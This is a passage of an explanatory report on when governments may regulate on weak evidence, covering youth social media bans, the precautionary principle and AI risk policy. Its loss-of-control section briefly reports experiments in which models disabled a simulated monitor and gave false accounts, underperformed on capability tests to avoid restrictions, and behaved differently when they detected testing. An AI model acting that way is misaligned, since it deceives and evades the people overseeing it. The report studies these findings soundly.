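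There are also signs of substitution in Australia. The share of children who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent, and more children used Pinterest, which the eSafety Commissioner had not listed as restricted. But children reported using social media as often as before, so messaging can't have replaced it on average. The first survey was just before the summer holidays and the second was after the new school year had begun, which could also have changed how children keep in touch. A commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) described children moving to YouTube Kids, but the official evaluation found that YouTube Kids use was almost unchanged (28.3 percent before, 29.1 percent after).

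China's 2021 rule comes closest to testing whether gaming harms schoolwork, because internet use apparently fell a good deal and grades did not improve. Gaming was probably not what held back the average student. But Wang's two papers differ on whether children switched to other online activities. The app data show more social media use, while the survey shows no rise in short-video use. The results also come from the pandemic, when schools had closed and children's routines were already disrupted. In South Korea, the shift to phone games looks like substitution, but sleep may have increased by only 1.5 minutes because late-night gaming had never kept most children up much later.

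The Australian surveys cannot yet test whether the threat was smaller than believed, because too few children have lost access. The share of children with accounts fell by about ten percentage points. If losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.11 standard deviations, the gain among young women in the experiment that paid Instagram users to stay off it, average wellbeing would improve by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small would take about 160,000 children in each group, and the official follow-up had 803.

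Comparing the children who lost their accounts with those who kept them would not solve the problem. About 104 children had lost theirs and about 297 still had one, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 0.32 standard deviations, which is three times the assumed benefit. The two groups probably also differed from the start. A child whose parents reported the account, or who gave an honest date of birth, may already have had closer supervision or less interest in social media.

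More time will help if enforcement improves. Regulators could compare platforms that check ages strictly with those that don't. Plans for the official evaluation include tracking some children's phones, which would make it less reliant on what children report. Barnes and colleagues expect the law to do most for children who are too young to have started using social media, and think its full effects may not be evident for a decade.

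Barnes and colleagues planned their next survey for December 2026, and the Australian government's review of the law is likely to begin in 2027. Other governments are not waiting for the results. In June 2026 the British government announced its own restriction for under-16s, and France's National Assembly had already voted for one covering under-15s.

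## When it is right to act on weak evidence

The British government announced its restriction on under-16s' social media before anyone knew whether Australia's had helped. Acting this early can be reasonable because, if a threat is real, the harm continues while researchers study it, and a government that always waits for proof will sometimes act too late. Whether weak evidence is enough depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of it the rule would prevent, what burdens the rule would impose and how easily the government could undo it.

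### How likely does the threat have to be?

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, and h the harm that a perfect rule would prevent each year if it is. An actual rule prevents only a share of that harm, e, and costs c a year. On average it prevents p × e × h, so it pays if

p × e × h > c

The formula restates the five links between a threat claim and a rule. Evidence on exposure, effect and harm determines p and h, and evidence on whether the rule reduces exposure determines e. The rule's burden is c, which includes whatever people lose because of it, such as the Spanish some children stopped learning after the hypothetical ban on streaks. Comparing harm with burden requires a common unit, which is hard to find when the harm is one teenager's depression and the burden is another's lost friendships. Legislators who decide by instinct make the same comparison without stating it.

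Suppose a threat would cause 100 units of harm if it were real, and a rule would prevent 80 percent of that harm but cause 2 units of its own. The rule is expected to do more good than harm if the chance that the threat is real is above 2.5 percent, so a government that is 95 percent sure the threat is imaginary should still act.

This assumes that the government can switch the rule on and off for nothing. Most rules also have a set-up cost, K, that nobody gets back, such as the price of building an age-checking system or the loss of the businesses that close. Suppose too that everyone will learn the truth after a year, whether or not the government acts. A government that acts now pays K + c in the first year and prevents p × e × h on average. A government that waits saves K + c, but has to pay K a year later if the threat proves real, which has probability p. From then on the two governments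 are in the same position, with a rule if the threat is real and no rule if it isn't. Waiting therefore saves c + (1 − p) × K on average, and acting now is better if

p × e × h > c + (1 − p) × K

This is the same as requiring p to be above (c + K) / (e × h + K). The threshold is 12/90, or about 13 percent, if K = 10, and 2.5 percent if K = 0. A government that can set up a rule cheaply and repeal it without lasting losses needs much less evidence to justify it.

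The other assumptions matter at least as much. The table gives the lowest p at which acting now is better over ten years.

| Situation | K = 10 | K = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 13% | 2.5% |
| The rule prevents only a tenth of the harm (e = 0.1) | 60% | 20% |
| Each year's harm lasts for ten years | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Under the rule, nobody learns the truth | 28% | 20% |
| Nobody learns the truth with or without the rule | 3.75% | 2.5% |

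An ineffective rule needs far stronger evidence that the threat is real. After three months, Australia's account rule had cut children's use of restricted platforms by about a twentieth. If harm is proportional to the number of users, e was about 0.05, and with K = 10 the threat would have to be 80 percent likely to justify the rule. If e fell below 0.02, the rule would not be justified even if the threat were certain.

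A government needs less evidence to act when the harm is irreversible, because it cannot later undo the damage done while it waited. For example, a cancer persists after its cause is removed, while lost sleep mostly does not.

A ban that stops people from learning whether the threat is real raises the threshold. If the threat is imaginary, the government then pays c every year instead of once, and K becomes K + 9c. Free repeal helps little if nobody finds out that the rule is unnecessary. The calculation is the same if researchers find out but legislators leave the rule in place. Britain and the EU did this with subliminal advertising, though that ban costs so little that almost any p would justify it.

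Waiting is also worth much less if nobody is using the time to study the threat. In the last row of the table, a rule with K = 10 needs a probability of 3.75 percent instead of 13 percent. If companies ask legislators to wait for better evidence but withhold the data, the legislators learn nothing from the delay.

Nobody can measure p precisely when the evidence is weak, but a legislator only has to judge whether it is above or below the threshold. The formula is easier to abuse by exaggerating h. When K is small, an advocate who makes the harm sound ten times worse needs only about a tenth of the probability to justify a rule, so the size of the harm needs evidence too.

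### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in what they require. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). If a threat of serious or irreversible damage exists, states should not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. So p need not be close to 100 percent before states act. The principle applies only when h is large, and it still takes account of c, but it does not specify how likely the damage has to be.

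The usual example of a strong version of the precautionary principle is the statement agreed in January 1998 by 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The text appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which helped to organise the meeting. The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established. It does not require the threat to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. But it also requires decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including no action.

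The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was an attempt to turn the principle into a procedure. It covers threats to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, so it could apply to teenagers' depression but hardly to political polarisation. Officials must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow. They should not use a lack of proof of cause and effect to justify inaction, and they should take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible. Whether to act is then a political decision, and funding research or informing the public can be enough.

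Any measure must be proportionate, so it should not aim for zero risk, and officials should consider less restrictive options before a total ban. It must not discriminate, and it must be consistent with measures in similar areas where the science is complete. Justice Scalia objected to a similar inconsistency when California restricted violent games but not violent cartoons. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, although the Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations.

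Under the last two conditions, officials must review the measure as the science develops, and they may make producers responsible for supplying the missing evidence. The Commission sets no fixed end date and lets a measure stay in place as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. Such a rule could last forever if nobody did the research, so the duty to produce evidence is essential. Yet the Commission makes that duty optional, to be decided case by case. It points to a stricter model in the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets a country adopt a provisional measure on insufficient evidence but requires it to seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

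The Commission also mentions a way to keep bans from preventing learning. Some products, such as medicines and pesticides, need approval before sale, but regulators may exceptionally allow an unapproved substance for tests.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The best-known critic of the precautionary principle is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version as a truism that is useful against people who demand certainty. He objects to the strong version, which he takes to require regulation of any plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid every option and give no guidance.

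In the Dutch study by Beyens and colleagues, scrolling through social media left some teenagers feeling worse and many more feeling better. A strong precautionary principle would therefore require a ban, because social media might harm some teenagers, but also prohibit it, because the ban might harm others.

Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they consider only some of the risks. They feel losses more than equal gains, so they give more weight to the dangers of something new than to its possible benefits. They judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, and they picture the bad outcome without considering how likely it is. This would help explain why legislators reacted to the 1957 popcorn story, which was easy to imagine, although Sunstein's own examples are mostly environmental.

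For the weak version, he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might support more research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence a restriction. The formula leads to the same approach. Suppose a disclosure rule prevents a tenth of the harm and costs nothing to set up and 0.2 a year to run. With h = 100, it is worthwhile if p is above 2 percent. A legislator who put p at 5 percent should therefore require disclosure now and wait before introducing the ban with K = 10.

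Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein attacks an extreme position. On Sachs's account, the strong principle is a rule about the burden of proof. Regulation is the default when a product poses a serious threat, and the firm that wants to sell it can overcome that default with evidence. American regulators already treat new medicines this way without being paralysed. By contrast, the 1976 law on toxic chemicals required the government to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a substance. Sachs blames this for the lack of basic toxicity data on most chemicals in everyday products, because firms had little reason to look for dangers that only the government had to prove.

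This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis. Sachs allows the firm to make its case by showing that the benefits outweigh the costs, so the weighing that Sunstein wants still takes place. The two disagree mainly about who should lose when the evidence is unclear. Breyer and Scalia disagreed about the same thing in the video games case.

Sachs accepts that the strong principle does not suit every risk, and it suits media badly. A drug company can test a pill for a defined set of side effects before selling it. A comic-book publisher in 1954 could not have shown that no child would ever become delinquent after reading *Batman*, and requiring that proof before printing would have been censorship. The case for making a firm prove safety is stronger for a platform's design features, such as autoplay, because the firm can run the experiment and a rule about autoplay does not depend on the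 videos' content.

### Ruinous risks

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a strong principle but limits it to "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery, such as human extinction. The paper argues that weighing costs and benefits doesn't work in such cases, because if the harm h is infinite, p × e × h is infinite for any p above zero, and no finite benefit can compensate.

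They also argue that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin once can give the same reasons for accepting it again. After about 7,000 such gambles, the chance of having been ruined passes one half and keeps rising towards certainty. A clean record so far is no reassurance, because anyone still able to consult it has not yet been ruined.

The restriction to ruin answers part of Sunstein's objection, since most choices do not put humanity at risk. But if refusing a technology also carried some tiny chance of ruin, both options would have infinite expected harm, and the argument would give no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are effectively zero, because the earth has survived countless natural variations over billions of years. So a regulator still needs a credible account of how a particular technology could cause ruin.

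Their own application of the precautionary principle shows how much depends on the account of how the harm could happen. They call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, but regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. The Parrott Lab, a crop laboratory at the University of Georgia, objects that their account of how these crops could cause worldwide famine ignores biological realities. If the lab is right, the calculation should not include an infinite harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the principle to the possibility of human extinction from AI, where the dispute is also about how the harm could happen.

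None of this supports banning subliminal advertisements or restricting video games. Taleb and colleagues say that where there is no risk of ruin, precaution is one consideration among others. They give cigarettes as an example, since there was a precautionary case against smoking long before the proof of harm was complete.

### Asbestos, saccharin and swine flu

Supporters of precaution often appeal to history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines 14 hazards that governments were slow to control. Reports of injuries from radiation began in 1896, and the first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. Asbestos later caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from the cancer mesothelioma, according to *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, edie's trade-press report on the study.

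All 14 cases are false negatives, meaning real threats that governments did not regulate adequately. They show how much harm delay can do, especially when a disease takes decades to appear, but not how often early warnings are right, because the editors picked warnings that had already proved right.

The editors looked for false positives, rules against threats that turned out not to be real. They invited industry to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner searched more systematically. They found 88 alleged false positives by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at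 least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
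| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The response to swine flu was the most harmful of the four. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the programme that December, because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

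Acting on a false alarm is not necessarily a bad decision. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a 1 percent chance of a repeat meant 700 expected deaths. But one member of the government's vaccine committee proposed a cheaper way to prepare, making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Other officials thought distributing it at that point would take too long.

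The other three mistakes did less damage. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not seem to apply to humans. Regulators were slow to approve irradiation, which kills bacteria in food, but food producers could also reduce contamination through better hygiene. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned as badly as the year before, but it did not.

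Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. Their sample gives them some support, because most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of health scares, who had every reason to choose their best examples. But this selection also means that the list isn't a fair sample of all precautionary rules, since it would leave out pointless rules that those critics didn't complain about.

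Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the analysis for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox argued that in some cases it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts, or statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the classification involves judgement, and they list all 88 cases so that others can check them.

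The result also depends on how the 32 disputed cases turn out. Hansen and Tickner judged the risk real in 28 of the 32 other cases and not real in four, so one in eight was a false alarm. If half of the disputed cases also proved to be false alarms, the proportion would be 20 in 64, or nearly one in three.

### Do these cases tell us anything about media and software?

None of the 88 cases concerns media content, games or software. The list includes mobile phones, but the worry was about radiation, not content. The Y2K bug, a feared computer failure at the start of 2000, is not on the list, although the European Environment Agency had suggested it for future study.

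Hansen and Tickner's definition would also exclude most of the mistakes media regulators could make. The American broadcasters' rule against subliminal messages and the Comics Code would not count, because the industries adopted them without a regulator's order. Britain's 1964 ban was a regulation, but later experiments have not ruled out small effects, so it would probably be classed as disputed. A rule against a real but tiny harm would count as a response to a real risk, however excessive the rule, and small effects are what media researchers most often find.

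The harms also appear at different speeds. Asbestos can damage someone's lungs decades before the disease appears, so waiting for cases meant waiting until many more people had been exposed. Most measured media effects appear within minutes or weeks, so a short delay for a good experiment is less dangerous. But a suicide is irreversible, and researchers cannot easily test what ten years of scrolling does to a child. Products also change faster than chemicals. An experiment on last year's feed may reveal little about this year's, and South Korea's curfew applied to computer games just as children were moving to phones.

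Substitutes limited the harm from some of the mistakes in Hansen and Tickner's list. Shoppers who avoided saccharin could eventually buy other sweeteners. But a teenager who loses touch with a group of friends online may not find another, and an adult cannot easily replace a book or an argument that the state has banned. The cost c is therefore often higher and harder to measure for media than for a food additive.

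One lesson seems to carry over to social media. Hansen and Tickner cite evidence that some industries recruited scientists to cast doubt on risks, whether or not the risks were real. Social media companies control even more of the evidence about their products than chemical firms did, so legislators should be wary of treating a lack of published findings of harm as a sign of safety.

To estimate how often alarms about media prove justified, researchers would have to list alarms as they arise, before the outcomes are known, and then follow each one. The European Environment Agency started from known disasters, and historians of moral panics start from known panics, so a legislator can't use either collection to estimate p, the probability that the next alarm is justified.

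## How much evidence should rules on AI risk require?

Some of the harms feared from artificial intelligence have never happened, so legislators cannot estimate their likelihood by counting past cases. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to use it.

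### A veto in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. On 24 September, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues published a short paper, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard", and wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also objected that existing rules singled out models using thresholds for training compute that had no solid evidence behind them.

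They still wanted governments to act, and recommended more research, more transparency, testing before release and reporting of harms afterwards. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would set out policy responses to possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could then still agree on what to do if it does.

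Five days later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a solution had to be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His specific objections were mostly that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, regardless of whether they were used for something risky, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The warning about smaller models was also a prediction, and he offered no data for it in the message.

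Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom was working on guardrails with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines evidence broadly because the science of testing AI is immature, counting systematic analysis of the technology and its context as well as randomised trials. It also recommends rules that would produce better evidence.

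An article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that demanding evidence of a catastrophe is a problem because people hope never to have any. Its writer suspected that some critics of SB 1047 were calling for "evidence-based" policy in order to avoid any regulation.

### Who supplies the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several reasons to think the available evidence understates the risks of AI. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

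Casper and colleagues also note that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, and testers can confirm that it has stopped, but subtler prejudice in how the model describes people is harder to detect. If policymakers consider only well-measured harms, they will neglect the rest.

Their last main concern is researchers' financial ties to industry. Technology companies fund or employ many of the academics who study AI. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 paper had business ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. Readers should have known about these ties, even though they do not make the paper's argument wrong. Many of the same researchers published a fuller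 version of their case in 2025 and listed such affiliations.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, a doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much thinner than the evidence against smoking was then. The comparison shows that people can use a demand for proof to delay regulation, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes the demand is doing so.

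If businesses held regulators to a high standard of evidence, one would expect their own submissions to be well documented. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues checked this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

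| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws about three times as often. Preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, made up 42 percent of all citations to research. Commenters in every group commonly cited their own organisation's work, and just 38 commenters accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

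Tran and colleagues found little sign that businesses were using these comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information. But they thought businesses' sparse citations conflicted with their calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delaying tactic. The data cannot show motives, and companies can also influence policy through lobbying and the press. Citation counts also do not measure the quality of the sources. A comment on comic books would have scored the same whether it cited Fredric Wertham or his best critic.

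### How far the two sides agree

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and reporting of serious incidents.

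Bommasani and colleagues had suggested several of the same measures in 2024, though they thought many details of transparency rules needed further study. By 2025 many of the same researchers were recommending that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for outsiders who test AI models in good faith. Both groups therefore support rules that generate evidence and accept that more burdensome restrictions need stronger evidence, which also follows from the earlier comparison of expected harm with a rule's burden.

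They still disagree about thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but they argue that if a threshold only decides who must register, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which could cost a small developer a lot.

It is also not always clear which rules are highly committal. According to Transformer, SB 1047 would have made companies write and follow their own safety plans, without dictating their contents. That looks like process regulation, but a company that must follow its own plan may have to cancel a product, which its investors would probably consider a serious restriction.

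### Evidence about a harm that has not happened

Researchers assessing an unprecedented harm have to study the steps that would lead to it, or smaller events of the same kind. They have five main sources of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

Incidents show that a harm is possible, but they rarely show how common it is. Bengio and colleagues report that most evidence on harm from fake AI content comes from databases of reported cases. Victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to come forward, so these databases miss many cases.

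**Uplift trials** measure how much better people perform a task with AI than with the internet alone. Researchers cannot legally or safely ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked in a lab tried to make bacteria produce a small protein fragment. Such trials can take months to plan and run, and by then newer models are available.

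**Model evaluations** test the AI system itself, usually with questions or simulated tasks. They are quick enough to run on every new model, but they do not show what a person could do with the model's answers. A model may also score too high because its training data included the questions, or too low because the testers did not know how to bring out its full abilities.

Theory explains why a harm might be expected and can suggest experiments. According to one theory, an AI system may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. Researchers tested this by training a system to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the usual spot. This result supports the theory's account of how such errors arise, but gives little evidence of how dangerous they will be in practice.

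**Expert forecasts** combine the other sources into a judgement. Druzin and colleagues, who argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI even without scientific certainty, cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the AI researchers surveyed believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But people can believe that something could happen and still think it very unlikely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimating the probability of such events is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

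Forecasts are more useful when they cover results that will soon be known, or when forecasters state which results would change their minds. A forecaster who was badly wrong about a laboratory trial deserves less trust when predicting a pandemic.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) would decide the results. In his veto message, Newsom listed deepfakes and threats to the democratic process among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that California was already addressing, while asking for more evidence about catastrophes.

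The evidence that AI-generated propaganda had a large effect is weak. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigating influence operations that used their products found little sign that the content was widely shared. Only about 1 percent of the material flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but getting people to see it often costs more than making it.

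Experiments do not suggest that each fake message is unusually powerful either. In one with 8,221 participants, propaganda written by AI raised agreement with its claims by 21 percentage points, and real covert propaganda written by people raised it by 23. The marginal risk therefore comes mainly from volume. (The conversations with chatbots that shifted voters' opinions in other experiments are a separate and better-supported concern.)

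The lack of known cases is informative here because a decisive deepfake could have appeared in many elections. If deepfakes decided one election in twenty, the chance of seeing no case in 60 elections would be about 5 percent. If investigators recognised only half of such cases, that chance would rise to about 22 percent, so the conclusion depends on how well they detect deepfakes. In one study, people correctly identified only 11 percent of AI-generated videos, and 22 percent when the videos carried warning labels, so some of the material that nobody flagged in 2024 may have been fake.

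The claim resembles the popcorn story in that many people assumed a brief, hidden trick would change the behaviour of large numbers of people. But the deepfakes existed, and people saw them. The weak evidence about elections is a reason not to justify a broad ban on political deepfakes by claiming that they are already deciding elections. It does not justify dismissing the well-documented harm that deepfakes do in fraud and sexual abuse.

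### Help with biological weapons

A lack of past attacks is much less reassuring when the event is rare and catastrophic. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a major AI-assisted biological attack at 1 percent a year, and another puts it at one in 10,000. The chance of three years without an attack is 97 percent if the first analyst is right and 99.97 percent if the second is, so three such years provide almost no evidence about who is right. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. A spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would have a 39 percent chance of surviving nine flights.

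Researchers have tested whether AI helps people do the kind of work that making a biological weapon would require. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

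Novices also do better on written tests when they can use AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. AI did not help on one test where everyone had already received the key research paper, so some of its usual benefit may come from finding the right information.

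Laboratory work is a more demanding test. It was unclear whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do, as a member of one trial's team wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial, reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time without their usual biological safeguards. Nobody received instructions beyond safety training and an introduction to AI tools.

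The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This is only weakly reassuring, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial would probably have missed any increase smaller than a tripling of the success rate.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, against 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker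 evidence than the main comparison, though it uses more of the data.

Participants' accounts suggest why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and over the eight weeks the people using AI became less convinced it was helping them.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues' range makes an effect that large unlikely for the models of mid-2025. The forecasts moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, perhaps because they learned from the trial or perhaps only because they copied one another.

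Today's models are considerably more capable than those of mid-2025, so the trial is not good evidence that they are harmless. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might be better at spotting a model's mistakes and get more out of it. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which most would-be attackers lack.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes the idea that a lack of hands-on skill will stop novices, citing, among other examples, a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the chemistry needed to make an explosive. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is different from making a virus. The low completion rates in the trial suggest that practical skill is still a substantial barrier. A few novices did overcome it in eight weeks without AI, so AI adds to a risk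 that already exists.

Unlike Vicary, Hong and colleagues described their methods and results, and they reported only a small, uncertain effect. The evidence supports testing each new model and keeping safeguards adjustable, but it does not yet show that AI has made an attack much more likely.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think it could lead to human extinction, while others think it is implausible or that people would notice the danger in time. For loss of control to happen, a system would need the ability to evade control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to resources that let it do damage.

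Researchers have found early signs of the first two in experiments. When they told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. The researchers observed AI systems directly, but in artificial situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Predicting a real loss of control from simulated sabotage requires at least as much extrapolation as predicting a fight at school from a noise blast in a laboratory.

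Bengio and colleagues concluded, from evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control because they failed at long tasks. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. A study cited by the United Nations panel found that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months, a rate equal to three- to eightfold growth in a year.

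Evidence from outside the laboratory has also grown. In July 2026 the panel reported a growing number of cases in which AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, violated their instructions. It also noted that leading developers had begun to restrict the release of models that exceeded the companies' own risk thresholds. That autumn OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. These events make the early steps of the threat model more credible, because real systems are now doing some of what theorists predicted. None of them was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, since people could still stop the systems.

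Researchers have documented several parts of loss of control, though nobody has demonstrated the whole, whereas Vicary documented no part of the effect he claimed in his popcorn study. Like Vicary, AI companies may gain when people believe that their product is powerful, but an incident that makes them look careless gives them a reason to understate the risk. Independent tests are therefore better evidence than a company's word, whether the company is warning of a danger or playing one down.

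Even independent tests can mislead, because AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Trials of subliminal advertising did not have this problem. Developers learn something important when a model fails a safety test, but a model that passes may be safe or may have detected the test. The more capable the model, the less reassuring a pass should be, unless testers can also examine how the model reached its answers and how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested.

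## Ways to keep a prohibition tied to evidence

When the studies behind a ban are discredited, nothing changes unless somebody has already decided what must follow. Britain and the EU kept renewing their bans on subliminal advertising partly because no clause required anyone to review the experiments. Legislators can write that requirement into a law in several ways, and governments have tried most of them, with mixed results.

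### A harm condition in the offence

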